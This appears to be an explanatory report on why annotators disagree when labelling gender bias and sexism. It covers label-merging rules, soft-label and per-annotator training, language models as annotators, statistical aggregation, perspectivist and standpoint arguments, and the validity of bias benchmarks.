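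A label already on the screen can strongly influence annotators. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this on a task unrelated to gender, in which 410 annotators identified themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, in excerpts from community conversations. Some annotators saw labels suggested by a language model, and others did not.

Annotators often accepted the language models' suggestions, which significantly changed how common the various labels were. They felt more confident but did not work faster. The models also appeared more accurate when the researchers tested them against these labels, because the annotators had copied some of the models' answers.

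The Edinburgh team's script likewise suggested labels for pronouns, gendered roles and job titles. An annotator can easily see that a script has mislabelled "he", but has less reason to reject a plausible suggestion that a biography contains a stereotype. Suggestions would therefore probably harm bias labels more than pronoun labels.

### Asking annotators how sure they are

Annotators who must answer yes or no cannot report that they are undecided. An "unsure" option would let them, but it would make agreement scores harder to compare. Suppose two annotators agree on 90 of 100 descriptions, and one of them would choose "unsure" for the other ten if it were offered. If the researchers leave out the unsure answers, agreement rises from 90% to 100%, even though neither annotator has changed their answers on the other 90 descriptions.

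*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment with AI annotators instead of people. Seven language models labelled Kern and colleagues' 3,000 tweets in 12 versions of the task, half of which also asked for a confidence score from 0% to 100%. Asking for the score raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points on average. It lowered the share labelled hate speech by 1 point, but that effect varied too much between models to be clearly different from zero.

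The models were consistent when Reiter and colleagues repeated the same version, with a median kappa of 0.91, but agreement fell to 0.76 when the same model labelled the tweets in a different version. The confidence scores were better at predicting whether a model would repeat its own answer than whether it would agree with a person.

These results are weak evidence about human annotators, because the same change can affect people and models differently. Asking about hate speech and offensive language together rather than separately lowered people's use of the offensive label by 6 points but raised the models' use of it by 2.7 points.

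A direct test of why annotators disagree about gender bias would give a random half of them an "unsure" option and require the others to choose. If the first half often chose "unsure" for the descriptions that divided the second half, many of the split votes would probably reflect indecision. If they rarely did, the split votes would more likely reflect firm differences of opinion.

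## Model experiments on merging disputed labels

Whichever question researchers ask, they get several answers per text, but an ordinary classifier can learn from only one. The rule for merging the answers can change how sexist a collection appears. Bazaid and Zubiaga published the votes on their Arabic YouTube comments (the MuDAS dataset), so the effect is easy to calculate.

| A comment counts as sexist if | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan | All |
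|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of three annotators says so | 62% | 50% | 63% | 58% |
| At least two say so | 43% | 35% | 49% | 42% |
| All three say so | 24% | 20% | 28% | 24% |

The rule for merging labels affects comparisons as well as totals. If one vote is enough, about the same share of Saudi and Moroccan comments is labelled sexist, but under a majority rule the Moroccan share is more than 6 percentage points higher.

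Any rule for merging disputed labels contradicts some annotators. Annotators disagreed on 34% of the comments, and a majority label contradicts one annotator in three on each of these, so even a program that predicted every majority label correctly would contradict about 11% of the individual judgements. The one-vote rule and the rule that all three must agree each contradict about 17%. A majority vote therefore contradicts the fewest judgements, but another rule may suit some purposes better. An archivist looking for passages to review might accept one vote, while a website that deletes posts might require all three.

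A majority rule can also leave texts without a label when the number of annotators is even, as with the EXIST tweets that split three to three. The totals that Plaza and colleagues report imply that this happened to 856 of the 6,920 training tweets, or 12%. The share was 12.7% among the Spanish tweets, so chance alone could well explain how often the majorities among women and men differed.

### Three ways to train on the same votes

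Bazaid and Zubiaga trained classifiers in three ways, each keeping a different amount of the annotators' disagreement. For example, one Saudi comment said that a wife's duty is to obey and raise the children, and two of three annotators called it sexist.

Training on majority labels turns the two votes into a plain "sexist". The classifier outputs a probability p that the comment is sexist, and the training procedure adjusts the classifier to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy:

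penalty = −t × ln(p) − (1 − t) × ln(1 − p)

The target t is 1 for "sexist". The penalty keeps falling as p approaches 1, so the classifier learns to be as confident about this comment as about one that all three annotators called sexist.

Training on soft labels uses the same formula with a target of 2/3. The penalty is lowest when p is also 2/3, and a very confident answer gets a larger penalty than a hesitant one.

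| Classifier's probability of "sexist" | Penalty with the majority label | Penalty with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 67% | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 1.03 |

The third method, which Bazaid and Zubiaga call perspectivist, gives the classifier a separate output for each annotator. For this comment the three targets are 1, 1 and 0. If the outputs are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the classifier has predicted two "sexist" votes and one against. These predictions can be combined into a majority label or a vote share. They also show which annotator would be expected to disagree, which a soft label does not record.

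A separate output for each annotator is practical in MuDAS because the same three people labelled every comment in a given dialect. In EXIST, each annotator read only about 57 tweets, which is very little data for learning one person's views.

### Better on contested comments, worse on the rest

Bazaid and Zubiaga applied all three methods to MARBERT and AraBERT, two small language models trained on Arabic text. They also tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a much larger OpenAI model, without training it on the dataset. In the prompts, they gave the model the annotators' definition of sexism and some labelled examples, then asked for either a yes-or-no answer or the number of annotators who would say yes.

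The researchers measured success on majority labels with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "sexist" and "not sexist". They also measured the distance between the predicted and actual shares of "sexist" votes, given here in percentage points. The results are for 1,347 test comments from all three dialects.

| Model | Method | Macro-F1 | Average gap in vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARBERT and AraBERT, averaged | Majority labels | 0.765 | 25 points |
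| MARBERT and AraBERT, averaged | Soft labels | 0.774 | 23 points |
| MARBERT and AraBERT, averaged | One output per annotator | 0.774 | 22 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Asked for yes or no | 0.799 | 23 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Asked for the number of votes | 0.809 | 20 points |

The training method made hardly any difference to macro-F1. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared the two newer methods with majority-label training 16 times across different test sets, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero every time. The gap in vote share clearly narrowed in only four comparisons and clearly widened in one.

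Soft labels had opposite effects on contested and unanimous comments. On contested comments, they brought MARBERT's predictions 13 points closer to the actual vote share and AraBERT's 11 points closer. On unanimous comments, they moved the two models' predictions 5 and 4 points further away. Because more than two thirds of the test comments were unanimous, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out in these averages.

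A classifier could produce this pattern by being less confident about every comment, even if it doesn't distinguish the comments that divide people from the rest. Suppose a classifier trained on majority labels gives every comment that looks sexist a 95% probability of being sexist, and one trained on soft labels gives 80%. The soft-label classifier is closer to the share of annotators who voted "sexist" when the vote was two to one (off by 13 points instead of 28) but further from it when the vote was unanimous (20 instead of 5).

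Bazaid and Zubiaga tested whether the models could pick out the contested comments. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, the best model was less certain about the contested one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 60% for a classifier that only counts words. GPT-5.6 Terra scored between 54% and 62%. A few soft-label models achieved a higher F1 for finding contested comments than a program that marks every comment as contested, but did so by marking too many. One marked 56% of the Egyptian comments, when only 25% were contested. A website that sent human reviewers only the comments its classifier was unsure about would therefore miss many that people disagree about.

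Some of this failure is unavoidable, because a single vote can decide whether a comment counts as contested. The annotators changed 6.6% of their labels when they saw a comment again. If those changes were independent, at least one of the three votes would change on nearly a fifth of comments, and no program could predict which ones.

A program that was given every majority label and treated every comment as unanimous would have an average gap of only about 10 points on this test set. The best result in the table is 20, so most of the remaining gap must come from mispredicting which way the votes lean, rather than how evenly people are divided.

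### Opposite mistakes, and a winner that depends on the rule

The two small models, when trained on majority labels, and GPT-5.6 Terra got the majority label wrong for 30–45% of contested comments and 9–23% of unanimous ones. Bazaid and Zubiaga point out that a randomly chosen annotator would also disagree with the majority on a third of contested comments, so many of these errors coincide with genuine disagreement. That is a fair objection to counting them as plain errors, but it doesn't show that the models had learned the dissenting annotator's view, since either answer on a contested comment matches at least one annotator. A coin toss would be wrong on 50% of contested comments, not far above the models' highest error rate of 45%.

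Although their macro-F1 scores were close, the models made different mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra labelled too many comments sexist, and false positives made up 71–86% of its errors. It applied the label to more than half of the comments that only one annotator had labelled sexist. MARBERT and AraBERT applied the label about as often as the majority of annotators did, but they missed 12–26% of the comments that all three annotators had labelled sexist, compared with 3–11% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

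The published rates are detailed enough to estimate roughly how GPT-5.6 Terra and AraBERT would have scored on the same test comments under other merging rules.

| Merging rule | GPT-5.6 Terra, share wrong | AraBERT, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One vote is enough | 19% | 28% |
| Majority | 20% | 21% |
| All three must agree | 31% | 25% |

Under a majority rule, GPT-5.6 Terra and AraBERT perform about equally well. GPT-5.6 Terra is clearly better if one vote is enough, and AraBERT is clearly better if all three must agree. A ranking of models based on merged labels therefore depends partly on how the researchers merged them. Developers could adjust either model to suit the rule, so the table doesn't show which could do better after adjustment.

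One person sorted 245 errors by type of comment. GPT-5.6 Terra alone had wrongly flagged 89 comments. Of these, 35 were religious advice or rules about modesty, such as a comment telling a woman that the hijab is an obligation, and 22 were neutral discussions of gender roles, money or law. All three annotators had called 23 of the 35 religious comments "not sexist", so most of the 35 were not borderline cases for them.

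The two small models missed 73 sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra caught. In 21 of them, the sexist generalisation was part of a longer comment, as in the pharmacist's remark about spinsters and divorced women. Another 20 prescribed a role for women or flattered them in a way that restricted them. Comments like these often contain no insult, and a model trained on a few thousand examples may depend heavily on insulting words.

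Bazaid and Zubiaga leave open whether GPT-5.6 Terra is biased against religious content or understands gender norms differently from the annotators. They note that the annotators did label comments that policed women's modesty as sexist. All 38 errors in the category "religious or modesty prescription" had the majority label "not sexist", and all eight in "modesty policing" had the label "sexist". But whoever sorted the errors may have seen these labels and used them to choose the category, in which case the distinction between the two categories would be circular.

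A small part of the over-flagging came from the definition in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged about 238 comments, many of them criticisms of men, when given a gender-neutral definition. The number fell to 206 when the prompt used the annotators' definition, which covers only sexism against women. An unclear or mismatched definition can therefore look like a difference in threshold.

Four language models designed for Arabic did worse than the small trained models. The best scored a macro-F1 of 0.693 on the combined test set, slightly below the word-counting classifier's 0.702. When the researchers asked Fanar, one of the four, how many of three annotators would say yes, it gave impossible answers such as 8, 9 or 10 for 71% of the comments.

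### How EXIST scores vote shares

EXIST is also an annual competition for programs that detect sexism, and since 2023 it has scored them against both majority labels and vote shares. For majority labels, the official score gives more credit for getting the rarer label right. On the 2023 test tweets, it adds 1.13 points for a correct "sexist" and 0.88 for a correct "not sexist", and subtracts 2.01 for any mistake. A perfect program would average 0.99.

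A team called Mario took the top three places when entries were scored against the majority label. Its best entry scored 0.66, which means it got about 89% of the labels right. When entries were scored against the vote shares, the team's came only 14th, 15th and 16th out of 54. Overconfidence seems to be the reason. Their cross-entropy was between 1.85 and 1.95, whereas answering 50% for every tweet would have given at most 1. The team must have given very high or very low probabilities to many tweets on which annotators were divided or leaned the other way.

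Plaza and colleagues also calculated that a program that always predicted the majority label correctly would score 1.20 out of a possible 3.12 against the vote shares, which shows how much information the merged label discards. But the best entry scored 0.90. As with MuDAS, the programs could still improve more by predicting the majority correctly than by estimating its size.

Two years later the competition reused the same tweets, as Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of EXIST 2025*, explain. The best score against vote shares rose to 1.06, still below the 1.20 for knowing only the majority. The best score on majority labels rose from 0.66 to 0.68, or less than one more correct label in every hundred. (The rescaled version of that score appears to have improved much more, from 0.785 to 0.841, mostly because the organisers changed the scale.)

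The 2025 winner on vote shares, from a team called GrootWatch, came 16th of 158 entries by majority label, but it was only about 3 or 4 percentage points less accurate than the majority-label winner. That winner, again from Mario, did not enter the vote-share ranking, which had 65 entries. The two rankings reward somewhat different things, but a difference in rank exaggerates how much the programs' performance differs.

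Separately, the published F1 scores of real entries are probably too low, especially for programs that tended to call tied tweets sexist. The organisers write that they removed tied tweets before scoring majority labels, and their official scores are consistent with this. But they report an F1 of 0.57 for a program that calls every tweet sexist, which is the result if the 269 tied test tweets count as mistakes. Without those tweets, it would be 0.63.

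### Memes, videos and body signals

The 2026 EXIST competition dropped tweets and used only memes and TikTok videos. According to the organisers' website, teams submitted 783 entries with single labels and 523 with vote shares. Entries with vote shares made up 40% of the total, up from a third in 2025.

The memes seem to be harder to judge than the tweets. Arcos, Rosso and Gomis-Vicent (2026) report in *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* a kappa of only 0.28 among the six annotators of each meme, and tied votes on 15% of the training memes.

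In *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026) describe a program they trained on soft labels. On the task of deciding whether a meme is sexist, the same version ranked fourth when scored against vote shares and 14th when scored against majority labels. The second score implies that it got about three quarters of the majority labels right. Fasulo and colleagues labelled a meme "sexist" whenever the predicted share of "sexist" votes was at least half. They did not check whether another cut-off worked better, and they suggest that adjusting it would have helped.

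Chaviaras, Lymperaiou and Voulodimos (2026) also trained their program to predict vote shares, but left out the training memes without a majority label because they considered these noise. This makes sense for predicting a majority label, but it is a strange choice for soft labels, because a meme with three votes on each side has a clear target of one half. The exclusion removed 614 of the best examples of an evenly divided vote from the training data.

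Pairs of students, a man and a woman, annotated the videos, and a merged label needed more than one vote. If each video had only two annotators, both had to agree. Chaviaras and colleagues report that 2,508 of the 2,524 training videos had a merged label for whether they were sexist, so the pairs would have disagreed on only 16. Agreement above 99% is hard to believe for independent judgements of this kind. Perhaps the students discussed the videos, or the organisers applied a different rule.

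The main new feature in 2026 was data from eye-tracking glasses, heart-rate watches and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The organisers hoped to capture unconscious reactions to sexism. Arcos and colleagues had recorded 16 people in their twenties and thirties this way, with at least two people viewing each meme.

Viewers spent an average of 13.7 seconds on memes that most annotators had labelled not sexist, 15.8 seconds on directly sexist ones and 17.6 seconds on ones that criticised sexism. Arcos and colleagues interpret the longer viewing times as a sign of greater mental effort. The differences are small compared with the standard deviation between viewings (9 to 12 seconds) and may arise partly because some memes have more text to read.

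Adding the body signals to a program that already used the text and image improved its ability to rank sexist memes above others by 3.4%. F1 for the category of misogyny and non-sexual violence rose by 26.3%, but that category contained only 51 memes, so a few correct answers could have produced most of that gain.

Fasulo and colleagues tested whether a linear combination of EEG readings could separate memes with different majority labels. The readings explained about 0.1% of the difference, no more than expected by chance (p = 0.60). A more complex pattern could still exist, and Arcos and colleagues' classifier was able to use one.

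The test may also be flawed. It covered 15,477 viewings, but Arcos and colleagues recorded EEG in only 7,714 of their 15,496 viewings, and eye movements in the rest. If Fasulo and colleagues filled in the missing readings, they would have made any real difference harder to detect. Chaviaras and colleagues also included body signals in their program, but they didn't compare two versions that differed only in whether they used those signals, so we can't tell from their results whether the signals helped.

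Arcos and colleagues call the body's responses an "objective signal of perception". A heart rate is objective, but a program learns which heart rates go with sexism from the annotators' majority label, so its predictions are open to the same disputes as that label. The 16 viewers whose responses were recorded were apparently not the people who had voted on the memes. To learn why annotators disagree, researchers would have to record the annotators themselves and compare those who called a meme sexist with those who didn't.

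### Language models in place of varied annotators

Having a language model imitate several people would be a cheaper way to obtain several viewpoints. Mohammadi and colleagues tried this in their 2025 study of the EXIST tweets by giving models demographic personas. The personas often failed to bring the models' labels closer to people's, and sometimes made them worse.

This is not surprising, given how little demographics explained about the human annotators. A persona such as "a woman aged 46 or over" contains almost no information about how a particular woman of that age would label a tweet. A model whose answers changed a lot with the persona would probably be exaggerating differences between groups.

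Competition entries that used demographics also had mixed results. In 2023 the JPM-UNED team trained separate models for annotators of different genders and ages. When scored against vote shares, its entry came 12th out of 54 for identifying sexist tweets but third out of 25 for identifying the writer's intention. In 2025 the mumule03 team gave its model the annotators' gender, age and ethnicity, and came 25th, 32nd and 57th in three rankings. These entries differed from their rivals in many other ways, so the ranks are only weak evidence about whether demographics help.

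A person's earlier labels should be more informative. Bazaid and Zubiaga showed each language model eight comments with one annotator's labels and asked it to judge new comments as that annotator would. This reduced GPT-5.6 Terra's errors in predicting the labels of individual Saudi and Egyptian annotators, compared with asking for a yes or no. For the Moroccan annotators, whose thresholds differed most, the error rate rose from 20.6% to 23.7%.

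Eight examples are probably too few to show a model how often an annotator says "sexist". The researchers matched the share of sexist examples in each prompt to the annotator's own rate. Among the Moroccan annotators, these rates ranged from 35% to 54%, so the prompts at the two extremes would contain about three and four sexist comments. A model can hardly infer such a gap from a difference of one example.

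In August 2026 Mohammadi and colleagues instead trained one model for each group of annotators with similar labelling habits. These groups differ far more than women and men do in how often they label tweets "sexist", but a new annotator has to label some tweets before anyone can assign them to a group. Comparing these models with a single soft-label model that uses a different cut-off for each group would show whether the separate models had learned anything beyond a threshold.

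If researchers use only one language model as an annotator, its labels may resemble some people's more than others'. On the Moroccan test comments, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed 83% and 85% of the time with the two annotators who chose "sexist" most often, but only 73% of the time with the third. This is mostly because the third annotator had a higher threshold for calling a comment sexist. The model labelled at least 56% of the comments sexist and the third annotator only 35%, so they could agree on at most about 79%.

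The Saudi results are harder to explain in this way. Two of the annotators called almost the same share of test comments sexist (46.9% and 46.2%), yet GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with one 73% of the time and with the other 80%. On about 450 comments, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. MARBERT and AraBERT, which were trained on the votes of all three Saudi annotators, agreed with these two about equally. GPT-5.6 Terra's labels apparently reflected a view of sexism closer to one annotator's than to the other's, so using it as the only annotator would have favoured that person's view without anyone choosing to.

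## Arguments about whether a disputed label can be correct

Favouring one annotator's view is a fault only if the other annotators' labels could be right. Some researchers think every text has a correct label, which annotators miss through carelessness or ignorance. Others think that conflicting labels can all be valid, that the people a bias affects are its best judges, or that a label is correct only relative to a definition.

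### One right answer and many mistakes

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the best-known statistical method for recovering a correct label from conflicting ones. They studied patient records, because several doctors can question the same patient and write down different answers. The method estimates how often each doctor errs without knowing the patient's true answer.

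It does this by comparing the doctors with one another. The usual procedure starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* gives a worked example that is easy to adapt to bias labels. Suppose that 20% of texts are biased and three annotators read one of the texts.

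| Annotator | Calls biased texts "biased" | Calls other texts "biased" | Label for this text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Biased |
| Second | 65% | 30% | Biased |
| Third | 90% | 20% | Not biased |

A majority vote would label this text biased. The model instead works out how likely these three labels would be in each case:

if biased: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

if not biased: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

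The probability that the text is biased is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%. It is this low because the first two annotators often call harmless texts biased, while the third seldom misses a biased one. A majority vote cannot account for these differences in threshold.

The calculation assumes that every text has exactly one true label and that, given this label, annotators make their mistakes independently. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this independence the key assumption. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that an annotator's behaviour must be constant and depend only on a text's true label. Under this assumption, annotators would recognise a subtly biased text as easily as an open insult.

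Annotators must also be right more often than wrong. The error guarantee in *Snorkel* (2017), which combines labels from many rough rules, requires the rules' average accuracy to be above one half. Passonneau and Carpenter concede that if too many annotators always give the wrong answer, the model cannot separate "the truth from the lies".

Annotators who share a blind spot are a more realistic problem. Suppose 200 texts fall into three groups and all the annotators behave alike.

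| Invented texts | Number | Share that each annotator calls biased |
|---|---|---|
| Openly biased | 50 | 90% |
| Subtly biased | 50 | 10% |
| Not biased | 100 | 10% |

Of the 200 texts, 100 are biased, and every annotator misses half of those. The model would instead estimate that 50 are biased, that 150 are not, and that every annotator is 90% accurate. These wrong estimates fit the labels perfectly because annotators treat the subtly biased texts exactly like the harmless ones. Adding annotators who miss the same biased texts would only increase the model's confidence in these estimates.

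AI annotators share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models was worth only about 2.0 to 2.4 independent judges. This implies a correlation of about 0.34 to 0.44 between the judges' errors, by the usual formula in which n judges with error correlation r are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) shows that when errors are correlated, a method that assumes independence can choose the wrong label with near-certainty, even if it is given each judge's accuracy.

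Statisticians have responded with more flexible models. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) allow some texts to be harder to label than others, and call the result a "consensus" category, which is a more modest aim than truth. *JABER* (2026) allows for judges agreeing either because the label is correct or because they share a bias. Such models help when the data favour one explanation. In the invented case the data favour neither, so researchers would need labels from people without the blind spot. To choose those people, they would already need some idea of which texts are biased.

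### Several valid labels

Dawid and Skene's model produces a "true" label for every text, even when a text has no single correct label. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) accepts that there is a single answer to whether "learn" is a verb, but not to whether a comment is toxic. She uses the term "variation" because "disagreement" implies that conflicting views cannot all be correct. She does not count mistakes caused by inattention as variation.

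*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2021) calls the resulting approach data perspectivism. According to *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, researchers who follow the weak version only collect and analyse the individual labels, while those who follow the strong version also keep them when training and testing models. Researchers can do either without believing that every label is correct.

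Some of the evidence for perspectivism comes from tasks that sound factual. Plank cites a study in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, which found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. Bazaid and Zubiaga add that this disagreement persisted as the researchers collected more ratings. Random slips therefore can't fully explain it, but a widespread misconception could also persist however many people researchers asked.

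Philosophers have long debated whether two contradictory labels can both be right. Max Kölbel has argued that some disagreements are faultless, meaning that one person believes a claim, another believes its opposite, and neither has made a mistake. The usual example is taste, where two people who argue over whether liquorice is delicious seem to contradict each other, yet it would be odd to say that one of them is wrong. Kölbel explains this by arguing that such claims are true only relative to a perspective. Critics answer that if the two people really contradict each other, one of them believes something false, and if they don't, each is only reporting a reaction.

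Some of the dispute over the Anderson note is about facts, and a reader who gets those wrong is at fault. But two readers could know the whole entry and the history of married women in medicine, agree that the cataloguer left her difficulty unexplained, and still disagree about the phrase "this just wasn't to be". One might think it makes an injustice look natural, and the other that it reports a disappointment tactfully. This could be a faultless disagreement, or one of them could care too little about unfairness to women, which most people would consider a fault, unlike disliking liquorice.

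Perspectivism is most vulnerable when a label reflects prejudice. An annotator might call the note unbiased because he thinks mothers of small children shouldn't practise medicine, and if all labels are valid, his is as good as anybody's. The worry is realistic. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* cites a 2022 study in which crowdworkers with racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. Liu and Roth distinguish ordinary disagreement from prejudice that shifts labels in a consistent direction, though they note that the two interact.

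A perspectivist can reply that a majority vote gives this man's judgement exactly as much weight as keeping all the labels does. Researchers who want to discount his judgement also need a separate record of it. So the objection counts against treating all labels as equally good, but hardly against weak perspectivism.

It is hard to tell from a label whether an annotator was prejudiced. One annotator might call a description unbiased out of prejudice, and another because it accurately reports what happened, but their labels would be identical. Researchers might be able to tell the two apart with a questionnaire about attitudes, but a prejudiced person can still give a label that others could defend. If researchers rejected labels because of annotators' opinions, they would also make the dataset agree with their own opinions.

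In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) are sympathetic to perspectivism but complain that its supporters often don't specify whether all views count equally, or which answers are unacceptable. An annotator might reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". The limits are much harder to set for hate speech. Fleisig and colleagues want researchers to state their limits anyway, so that others can contest them.

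They also warn against treating an unusual label as a sign of prejudice. An annotator far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but may know more about the subject than the others, in which case the average may be the prejudiced answer. They therefore recommend checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves rather than with each other. This is a sensible way to find careless annotators, but it would not catch the man in the example, who would give the same answer every time.

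### Judges with the relevant experience

If some judgements are better than others, researchers need a reason to prefer them. One reason comes from standpoint theory, a body of feminist philosophy and sociology, according to which people disadvantaged by an inequality are better placed to see it. Havens and colleagues quote the philosopher Sandra Harding, who wrote in 1995 that to understand the values behind dominant projects "one must start from the lives excluded as origins of their design". The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins stresses that inequalities combine, so Black women may see things that neither white women nor Black men do.

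Jiang and colleagues attribute to Harding the claim that only people with relevant experience can recognise subtle abuse such as stereotypes, which is stronger than the claim in the 1995 quotation. A man can start from women's lives by reading what women doctors of the 1920s wrote about their careers, though a woman who had lost a job when she married would probably be quicker to notice what the Anderson note leaves out.

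Fleisig and colleagues treat such experience as a kind of expertise, like the medical training needed to label medical data, and see no reason to ignore what members of an affected community know. This knowledge is easily lost when annotators are recruited in the ordinary way. If one annotator in ten has the relevant experience and three annotators read each text, those with the experience will be the majority on only about 3% of texts.

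Women disagree with one another about gender bias, which is a difficulty for standpoint theory. The Edinburgh and EDOS annotators were all women, and both groups disagreed most about subtle cases, where the theory ought to help most. If being a woman were enough to see gender bias correctly, they should have agreed more.

Standpoint theorists usually reply that people gain a standpoint by reflecting on their own position, often with others who share it, rather than having one automatically. Women's circumstances also differ, as Collins's work would suggest. This reply is less convincing for the Edinburgh annotators, who had similar training. It also becomes circular if only women who see the bias count as having reflected enough.

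A better reply is that experts disagree too. Two radiologists may read the same X-ray differently and both be far more reliable than a member of the public. So women may disagree with each other and still be better judges on average. But a biopsy can show which radiologist was right, and no such test can show whether a biographical note is biased.

It is also unclear whose experience would be relevant to the Anderson note. Candidates include women doctors, mothers who gave up a career of any kind, and her daughters, Kathleen and Margaret, who might have recognised "this just wasn't to be" as their mother's own phrase. These people could easily disagree. Fleisig and colleagues add that asking marginalised groups for more labels can burden them unduly, especially if the resulting system does little for them.

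### A stated definition and purpose

Researchers could avoid ranking the judges by treating each label as correct or incorrect only relative to a definition. If two annotators label the Anderson note differently because they use different definitions, they are answering different questions, so both can be right without appealing to faultless disagreement. This would also explain why detailed rules raise agreement so much.

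A labelling project has to define bias. Havens and colleagues argued in 2020 that all language is biased, because it records people's interpretations from a particular time, place and worldview. If annotators used the word in that sense, they would label every entry in the catalogue as biased, and a classifier trained on those labels would have no distinction to learn.

However, if the Anderson note is unbiased under the archive's definition, someone who objects to the note will reply that the definition is bad. The original argument then starts again, but it has improved because the two sides can now argue about the label's purpose. A broad definition suits a label that only sends a description to an archivist for review, while a narrower one is fairer if the label leads to public criticism of the cataloguer.

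Annotators seem to consider consequences even when nobody asks them to. Fleisig and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. People were less likely to report that an outfit broke the code than to report the features that made it break the code.

Usually the researchers choose the definition of bias. Havens and colleagues propose consulting five groups: the researchers, the people who produced the texts, the institutions that hold the texts, the people described in them, and the people who use them. They would start from the perspective of marginalised people but weigh each group's insights equally. This leaves open what to do when the groups want incompatible definitions, or when the person described has died, as Dr Anderson did in 1975. For people whom researchers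 can't consult, Havens and colleagues suggest writing an account of how the data came to exist, which is useful but doesn't give those people a say.

Consultation can also come too late. The Edinburgh workshop took place after the annotators had started, and holding it earlier might have changed what counted as an occupation.

A stated definition still leaves annotators with judgements to make. Havens and colleagues define gender-biased language with words such as "inequitable" and "judgmental", which themselves need interpretation. Philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call ideas like these thick concepts because they describe and evaluate at once. Calling someone cruel, for example, both describes their behaviour and condemns it. "Biased" usually works the same way, which is why a cataloguer might take offence at the word.

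Some philosophers think that one can separate the descriptive part of the label "gender biased" from the evaluative part. Researchers could then ask whether the Anderson note gives her marriage and children as the reason for her difficulty, whether it describes her brother's family in the same way, and whether any difference is unfair. If annotators disagreed only about the last question, their dispute would be about values, and a clearer description of the evidence would not resolve it.

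Other philosophers, including John McDowell, doubt that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept can be cleanly separated. In their view, people can't tell which new cases the concept covers unless they understand why anyone would use it to praise or condemn. A note reporting that a woman was "content to support her husband" would pass a check for descriptions that present marriage as an obstacle, but someone who objects to the Anderson note would probably object to this one too. If McDowell is right, no checklist can fully replace the word "biased", though asking the separate questions would still show where two annotators disagree.

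### High agreement and invalid tests

Without a definition of gender bias, nobody can check whether a label is valid, meaning that it measures the right thing. Agreement between annotators can't replace that check. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two annotators who always give the wrong answer agree perfectly.

Accurate annotators can also have a low kappa. Passonneau and Carpenter consider two annotators who are each 90% accurate on a task where 95% of items belong to one category. They calculate a kappa of −0.05, but they treat the two as agreeing on 90% of items. If the mistakes are independent, the annotators agree on 82% of items and kappa is 0.25, which is still very low given their accuracy.

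*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined the validity of four benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing AI systems. The benchmarks used pairs of short sentences written for the purpose, which concerned race, religion, nationality and occupation as well as gender.

Two of the benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, contain sentences written by crowdworkers. They measure how often a language model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped version of a sentence, and treat 50% as ideal. The other two, WinoBias and Winogender, contain sentences written by researchers. They test whether a program identifies whom "he" or "she" refers to more accurately when the pronoun matches the usual gender of an occupation.

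The paper's title comes from a StereoSet test labelled as being about race. The test opens with a remark about liking "Norweigan salmon" (misspelled). The model must then judge whether the next sentence is more likely to say that an exchange student became the star of the art shows and drama performances or the star of the football team. Norwegian is a nationality and here describes a fish, and neither continuation has anything to do with salmon, so it is impossible to say what a model's preference would reveal.

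Four of the researchers listed the kinds of fault they found, then checked random samples of 100 tests from each benchmark and all 120 from Winogender.

| Benchmark | Pairs | No fault found | No fault, or only basic ones such as spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 2,106 | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, between sentences | 2,123 | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, solvable from grammar | 792 | 38% | 48% |
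| WinoBias, needing world knowledge | 792 | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 120 | 58% | 59% |

Proofreading would therefore fix few of the tests. Many of the remaining faults arise because the benchmarks lack a clear definition of a stereotype. For example, one CrowS-Pairs test compares a Scottish horse with an American one, and another compares women with house burglars.

Some test sentences have subtler faults. A pair of sentences, one calling a mother "caring" and the other "mean", shows whether a model associates mothers with kindness. To detect the more harmful belief that mothers are more caring than fathers, the pair would have to change the parent instead of the adjective. In one WinoBias test, a labourer wins an argument with a clerk because "he" or "she" was stronger, which mixes a stereotype about jobs with one about strength.

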